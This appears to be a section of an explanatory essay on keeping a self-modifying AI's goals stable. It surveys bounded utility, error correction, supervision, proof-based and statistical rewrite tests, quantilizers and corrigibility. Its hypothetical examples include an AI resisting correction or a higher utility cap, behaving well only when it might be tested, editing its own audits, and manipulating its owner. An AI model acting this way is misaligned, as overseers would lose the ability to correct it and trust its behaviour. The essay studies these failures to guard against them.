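*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends a view close to recklessness. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson agrees that choosing the research seems absurd but doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives are worse. For example, if the total value of the world has a limit, the importance of helping people today could depend on how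 well life went in ancient Egypt.

Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite one. They imagine that our descendants could build a utopia but instead devote nearly all their resources to seeking infinite value, which is impossible to achieve. An AI with this attitude could abandon its ordinary work without any change to its stored goal.

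Others look for a middle position. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the objections affect only certain moderate views and that the rest are also problems for fanatics. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* finds that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. That range gives an AI's designer some freedom but doesn't determine where to set a limit or threshold.

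Beckstead and Thomas's last result bears on Armstrong's case. Suppose an agent is unsure which theory of value is right and maximizes expected utility across the theories. If it prefers any option that ranks higher under all of them, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. One unbounded function in the sum, however small its weight, makes the total unbounded, so the agent becomes reckless. Every goal to which the agent gives any weight therefore needs a limit, not just the likely one.

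The agent could instead follow only the theory it considers most likely, which would stop an improbable goal from taking over. But if two goals had probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, an error of 0.2 percentage points could make the agent switch entirely from one to the other.

### Ordinary errors remain

These protections don't prevent the growing losses of an agent that rewrites itself. Tětek and colleagues limit utility to between 0 and 1 at each step, so no mugger could offer their agents an enormous payoff. The ε-optimizer can still lose all the utility it could have gained, and lowering the limit would only reduce that amount.

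Limiting the payoff at each step doesn't by itself limit the total over an endless future. Adding discounting does, and Tětek and colleagues give avoiding infinite totals as one reason for using it. But discounting also gives little weight to distant collapses, so in their model it helps to create the problem.

The other two protections are no more useful here. The program that waters for 917 days and then stops isn't acting on a promise of an enormous payoff. Its collapse is certain, so a rule about small probabilities doesn't apply. The program that dried its crop forever also had ordinary stakes. Preventing errors like these requires a separate remedy, such as checking each new version against the original goal.

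The protections make it possible to limit the damage from a single error. If an agent's probability for a payoff of size M is wrong by ε, its estimate of the expected payoff is wrong by εM. With M = 100, an error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 1. If M has no limit, even a tiny error can shift the estimate by any amount. Tětek and colleagues' bounds for agents with faulty knowledge are finite only because utility is limited. A limit would also remove the greenhouse program's reason to sell control of its code. In Armstrong's case, it would remove the AI's reason to operate if it applied to every goal the AI considered.

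### When the protection is set wrongly

A badly chosen limit is an error in the utility function, and it always pushes decisions in the same direction. Suppose the programmers cap the greenhouse program's utility at 1,000 healthy plants, and the owner later expands to 5,000. The program has no reason to keep the other 4,000 alive, and if its goal also gives some weight to saving water, it will let them die. More computing power won't help, because the program is already doing the best it can under its utility function. It may also resist a higher cap, because watering the extra plants would use water without adding any utility under the current cap. The loss grows as the greenhouse expands, even though the goal stays as the programmers wrote it.

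A badly chosen threshold can allow the goal to change. Gwern describes a person who ignores any chance of one in 20 or less. A friend offers to roll a 20-sided die, paying the person a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and taking everything they own on a 20. The person sees no risk, keeps playing, and is more likely than not to be ruined within 14 rolls.

Rewriting code can be the same kind of game. Suppose each rewrite makes the greenhouse program slightly faster but carries the independent one-in-a-million risk of corruption discussed earlier. Over a million rewrites, the chance of at least one corruption is 63%. If the program ignores chances below one in 100,000, it treats every rewrite as an improvement with no risk. Without that threshold, it would count the risk each time and might stop if it valued its goal highly enough.

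Applying the threshold to the whole plan instead of to each rewrite would help only if the program plans far enough ahead. It would reject a plan to make a million rewrites, because a 63% risk is far too large to ignore. But if it plans five rewrites at a time, the risk of each plan is five in a million, which is below the threshold, so it will carry out 200,000 such plans and make all million rewrites.

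## What other safeguards have been proposed, and what does each one stop?

Researchers have proposed separate remedies for ordinary errors in storing a goal, learning from experience or choosing a successor.

### Copying errors

The greenhouse program's utility function is stored in a file, which a hardware fault can change without any decision by the program. This is the easiest kind of error to prevent. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes the basic method, which is to keep several copies of the file and use the version that most of them share.

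Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. At the end of the year, the program sets every copy to the value that most of them have.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |

Error-correcting codes do the same job with less storage. Three copies take three times the space, but at this error rate a code can in theory make errors in a long file as rare as we like with about 9% extra space. The best modern codes come close to this limit.

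Calculations need protection too, because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. A system can guard against this by splitting the calculation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on the most common answer. The number of repetitions per part grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a calculation with w operations takes about w·log(w) operations in total. Each part of a trillion-operation calculation needs only about twice as many repetitions as each part of a million-operation one.

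These methods rely on errors being independent, which is a reasonable assumption for small hardware faults. But a meteor that hits the computer would destroy every copy on it, so Finnveden and colleagues recommend storing copies far apart. They also point out that large accidents are usually easy to notice, so someone can replace the lost copy.

Hardware faults are therefore not a serious obstacle to keeping a goal. But error correction only ensures that the computer correctly stores and runs what the program specifies. If the program decides to replace plant health with a count of green pixels, it will write the new function to all seven copies, and the vote won't detect the change. The same limit applies to a language model whose goals are mixed in with the rest of its weights. A backup of the weights preserves the whole earlier model, which helps only if someone restores it.

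### Using old versions as judges

Resetting the greenhouse program to a backup undoes any later change in its goal, but also erases what it has learned about this year's pests. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having experienced versions do the work while copies that have changed less supervise them. For example, one copy might spend months designing a new irrigation system, while others that have spent far less time on the subject have to approve each design. The supervisors may not know enough to recognise the best design, but they can still block a catastrophic one.

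A supervisor also has to distinguish a version that has learned something from one whose goal has drifted. One sign of drift is that the experienced version contradicts something the original goal clearly states. Another is that a fresh copy reads an accurate summary of the experienced version's plans and concludes that this version has broken a rule the fresh copy never wanted broken. A third is that the conclusion depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the program heard the arguments. The owner can test for this by giving ten fresh copies the same evidence in different orders. If six would let the strawberries die and four wouldn't, the evidence wasn't enough to decide the question.

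Voting can also reduce random drift. If five experienced versions of an agent each have an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if they all learned from the same misleading report, the vote may be no more accurate than a single version's judgment.

The owner can also test a version in simulated situations, including emergencies, before trusting it. The main objection is that a program with a changed goal could behave well whenever it might be in a test. Testers who are at least as capable as the program can look for clues that would reveal the test, but they can't simulate everything. For example, they can't find the two prime factors of a large enough number, though anyone who sees the factors can check them by multiplying. A program could behave well until it saw those factors. Long stretches of time also take a lot of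 computation to simulate.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that supervisors could take over whenever an agent meets an input clearly unlike anything in its tests, and could inspect its internal computations for signs of a changed goal. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal sources of drift it wanted to, but they have in mind one that has no serious rivals, can spend heavily on checking, and can refuse to use any AI it doesn't understand. A company racing its competitors is in a much weaker position.

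Strict supervision also blocks changes that the owner might welcome. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid its AI systems to study philosophy, which would preserve the institution's values even if they made no sense. *AGI and Lock-in* also warns that constantly resetting and testing AI systems might harm them if they have morally important interests.

Current systems use much simpler safeguards. Sahoo and colleagues stopped a model's self-revision when their drift index passed a warning level, but they set that level using only 18 tasks with three cycles each. The index was still trending upwards on 68 of the 189 tasks in the main experiment. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found few demonstrations of a system continuing to adapt safely after a repair. They also warn that an agent that can edit its own auditing or rollback procedures could make later supervision useless.

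### Proof before every rewrite

A supervisor can approve a bad rewrite by mistake. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would require a mathematical proof instead. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one.

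Another safeguard is to let an agent rewrite itself only after it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. If its axioms are true, every rewrite it makes is an improvement by its original utility function. The optimizer's curse can't mislead it, because it never adopts a rewrite based on a lucky estimate. It could still go wrong if an axiom were false. For example, a greenhouse program with a false axiom about how roots absorb water might validly prove that it should flood the beds.

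The machine would also have to reject good rewrites that it couldn't prove were good. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the practical difficulty is obtaining a suitable model and proof for a complex learning system.

A deeper problem arises when the successor will also act on proofs. Suppose the greenhouse program considers building a faster program that takes an action only after proving that it is good. The first program can't work out all of its successor's actions in advance, because it is building the successor to make decisions it can't make itself. It has to reason more generally:

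1. The successor will do only what it has proved to be good.
2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. So whatever it does will be good.

If both programs use the same axioms, the first program can't prove step 2. According to Löb's theorem, which was also behind the mistake with the $5 and the $10, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this system can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. If it could prove that implication for every statement, it could prove 0 = 1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

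The first program could trust a successor with weaker axioms if its own axioms included the claim that the weaker ones are reliable. But that successor could trust only a program with still weaker axioms. With ten layers of such claims, the chain would end after ten successors, each able to prove less than the one before. So the obstacle prevents a proof-based agent from building a successor as good at reasoning as itself, even when doing so would be safe, but it doesn't make the agent's goals drift.

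### Trust without proof

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results. In that paper, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't modify that self when given the chance.

Many agents fail this test even without making a calculation error. Suppose a being that can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. But if it could rewrite itself before the flip, it would become an agent that pays.

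Updateless decision theory is meant to remove this reason for self-modification. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning how the coin landed, so it pays the $10 without rewriting itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They assume that the agent's results depend only on how it behaves, not on how its code is written, so it could achieve anything a rewrite would by behaving as the rewritten agent would from the start. But this agent plans its response to every possible observation in a single computation, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee.

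A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, but it can fall into a trap. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, so it would gain from being rewritten to always press green. Demski and colleagues' first proof for this kind of agent assumes that it never meets such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". The final theorem in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* still requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

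That paper extends the theorem to agents that make errors. If the agent's reasoning about its own later choices is off by at most ε, it will never rate rewriting itself more than ε above its best ordinary action. Under further conditions, the agent's average attraction to rewriting itself approaches zero as it keeps learning.

This is encouraging because it applies to agents that make mistakes. But the average temptation can approach zero while large temptations continue. If a rewrite wrongly looks better by 1 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the average temptation over the first million days is only 0.000006, but the agent has had six chances to make a permanent mistake.

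### A budget for mistakes

Developers of current AI agents rarely prove anything about a rewrite. Many test it on a set of problems and keep it if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong for small language models solving school mathematics problems, with another model suggesting edits to their instructions. The experiment reused the same 40 test problems in every round and checked each accepted edit on 120 others.

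When the agent's original instructions contained one seriously harmful line, the usual method generally found the improvement, but 30–42% of the edits it accepted didn't help and 10–33% did harm. When no real improvement was available, it still accepted 13–21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them were useless or harmful. The worst-affected agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. These results show the optimizer's curse in a real, though very simple, self-modifying system.

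ZayxShawn's alternative resembles a series of bets on the new version. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and problems that both solve or both fail don't count. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the new version is right, and halves each time only the old version is right. The agent adopts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row for the new version, or ten wins and one loss.

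If the edit makes no difference, each bet is fair and the average stake stays at 1. At most one useless edit in 20 can ever reach a stake of 20, since otherwise the average would be higher than 1, so the test can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 without raising the 5% risk of accepting a useless edit. In the experiments with the harmful line, the test accepted only the one real improvement.

The test can also miss improvements. If the new version wins 60% of the problems that count, betting half the stake each time will tend to shrink it, because the new version has to win about 63% for the stake to tend to grow. Betting a fifth each time would work better here, and the stake would typically reach 20 after roughly 150 such problems.

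The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If an agent tests 100 useless edits, it could accept five on average, and if the errors are independent it could have a 99% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues instead set a limit for the agent's whole lifetime and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules gives test number k a share of

δ/[k(k + 1)],

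where δ is the total allowance. These shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so almost everything cancels when we add them. With an allowance of 5% and the same half-stake bets, the tests would look like this:

| Test | Allowed chance of a wrong approval | Stake needed | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
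| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 20 million | 42 |

The agent has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a rewrite that doesn't improve the score, however many rewrites it considers and whether or not the errors are independent. This addresses the danger of small risks adding up over a million rewrites. The evidence required grows slowly, from ten wins in a row at the first test to 42 at the thousandth.

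The drawback is that the agent rejects more real improvements. Wu and colleagues considered a rewrite that wins 55% of comparisons. With up to 512 comparisons, their test would accept it 28.7% of the time at a 5% limit, but only 4.6% of the time as the tenth test in the schedule. The size of the bets was partly responsible, but even the best possible test would have accepted it less than 15% of the time. If the evidence for each test stays limited in this way, the agent will eventually stop accepting rewrites.

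It isn't clear that the stricter budget is worth this drawback in practice. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. With only a quick test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. The lifetime budget reduced this to zero but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A separate 5% limit for each change also reduced it to zero, with less testing. In other simulations, the lifetime budget prevented more errors than the separate limits, but nearly all the additional errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and its final results were worse.

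*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a looser budget. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, so each accepted change allows more risk later. In tests on question answering and programming, the share of accepted changes that made the agent worse fell from 45.59% under the usual method to 2.78%. The agents also ended with higher scores than under stricter statistical tests.

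This is weaker protection for a goal that has to survive many rewrites. If an agent accepts 1,000 changes, a 5% limit allows about 50 harmful ones. The designer can also set a tolerance below which a loss doesn't count as harmful. With a tolerance of 0.01, a hundred changes that each lower the score by just under 0.01 could reduce a perfect score almost to zero without any of them counting as harmful. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software that named this kind of decline "bio-creep". It didn't happen in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the largest fall from an earlier high averaged only 0.047 percentage points.

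All these budgets limit errors in measuring a score, so they can't help if the score is wrong. A rewrite that changes the agent's goal will pass if it also improves the test result. The watering program that stops after 917 days would score perfectly in any shorter trial. The budgets also work only if the agent can't edit the test or the record of how much of the budget it has used.

Even with a sound score, an agent that proposes its own rewrites might learn to exploit weaknesses in the test, and each accepted rewrite may change the situations the agent will face. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on the lifetime budget, acknowledges that nobody has proved the combined system safe under these conditions.

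### Optimizing less hard

An agent that searches less hard for the best action is less exposed to the optimizer's curse and to flaws in its utility function. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates a flawed utility function with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

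A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human gardener might take, and the probability of each. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was for the gardener. Suppose the utility function ranks every action that would ruin the greenhouse first. A maximizer would then ruin it every time, but if the gardener would ruin it one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 10% would ruin it at most one time in 1,000.

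A smaller q improves performance but increases the risk. If the value of the gardener's actions follows a bell curve, the top 10% are on average 1.8 standard deviations better than usual, and the top 1% are 2.7 standard deviations better. Lowering q from 10% to 1% also raises the limit on the risk from 10 times the gardener's to 100 times. *explained simply quantilizers* describes a theorem of Taylor's that no other method can do better if all we know about the hidden harm is that ordinary behaviour keeps it within a certain limit. It also notes that developers already do something similar when they train language models, by penalising a model for moving too far from an earlier version.

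The guarantee can weaken when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, each of which the gardener would take 1% of the time. The probability that the gardener takes all ten is 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer with q = 10% could take each one 10% of the time, which would make the disaster ten billion times more likely, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Choosing from complete ten-step plans would limit the risk to at most ten times the gardener's. But the quantilizer would then need a good model of the plans people make, and the top 10% of those may not be much better than what people already do. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter.

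Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target utility instead of telling it to maximize utility, so it has no reason to pursue an extreme plan if an ordinary one meets the target. In the first greenhouse example, watering had an expected utility of 0.78 and leaving the plants dry had 0.58. With a target of 0.70, the program could water with 60% probability, because 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.70. For longer tasks, the agent works out the lowest and highest results it could expect after each action and sets a target within that range for the next step.

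A target for the average result still allows reckless gambles. For example, a 70% chance of perfect plants and a 30% chance of dead ones also averages 0.70. The designer can deal with this by adding other requirements, such as a preference for predictable results. The agent has room to satisfy them because many plans can meet the target.

Both designs make an agent less likely to seek out a harmful rewrite that looks excellent, but they also weaken its reasons for keeping its goal. Theorem 16 holds because a perfect maximizer rejects any successor that is even slightly worse. A program with a target of 0.70 can accept a successor with a different goal, as long as it expects that successor to meet the target. A quantilizer may also replace itself with a maximizer. If the gardener would build a maximizer one time in 10,000, and the quantilizer ranks that action highly, then with q = 10% the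 quantilizer will build one up to one time in 1,000.

### Correction from outside

The owner may also need to correct the agent after something has gone wrong. Demski and colleagues describe a corrigible agent as one that doesn't want to resist or manipulate a person who comes to modify it. They see this as another form of trust, in which the AI is content to leave people's decisions alone. An agent that protects its present utility function would usually not be corrigible in this sense.

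A designer could instead make the agent corrigible, meaning that it wants to do what its owner wants, including accepting correction. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such an agent doesn't have to be perfect at first. If it is corrigible enough, it will help its owner find and repair its remaining flaws, because the owner wants that too. He compares this to a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push. If he is right, a corrigible agent has a reason to undo past drift.

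Critics object that the wish to be corrected can drift too. Let x be the agent's deviation from full corrigibility, where 0 means fully corrigible and 1 means it resists all correction. Suppose that at each rewrite the agent repairs 1% of this deviation, multiplied by its remaining willingness to be corrected, 1 − x. The repair is then 0.01x(1 − x), which is at most 0.0025.

If each rewrite also adds a bias of 0.001, x settles at about 0.11, and the agent can recover from an accident as long as x stays below about 0.89. But if the bias is 0.003, the repair never offsets it, and x reaches 1 after about 1,000 rewrites. A repair that kept its full strength would have held x at 0.3. So self-correction may be real but too weak to stop the drift. These numbers are invented, and the argument for self-correction depends on how large the bias and the repair would be in a real agent.

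Defenders can reply that a corrigible agent would foresee this danger. It could ask its owner to inspect it early, or stop rewriting itself until someone had checked the last version. This works for drift that the agent can recognise, but its idea of "what the owner wants" could gradually become "what the owner will praise". It would then examine itself, find nothing wrong, and perhaps repair itself in the wrong direction.

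The owner could still point out the mistake, and the agent might listen, which is an advantage over a fixed utility function. If the agent's goal is to do what its owner wants, misunderstanding what the owner wants is a factual error that better information can correct.

The advantage lasts only while the agent cares what the owner wants and leaves the owner free to decide. An agent that changes its owner's wishes, by persuasion or by the brain surgery in Armstrong's example, also changes the standard meant to correct it. Someone else could pose as the owner, much as anyone could have faked the security review that swayed the coding agents. An agent that accepts correction therefore needs a reliable way to check who is correcting it.
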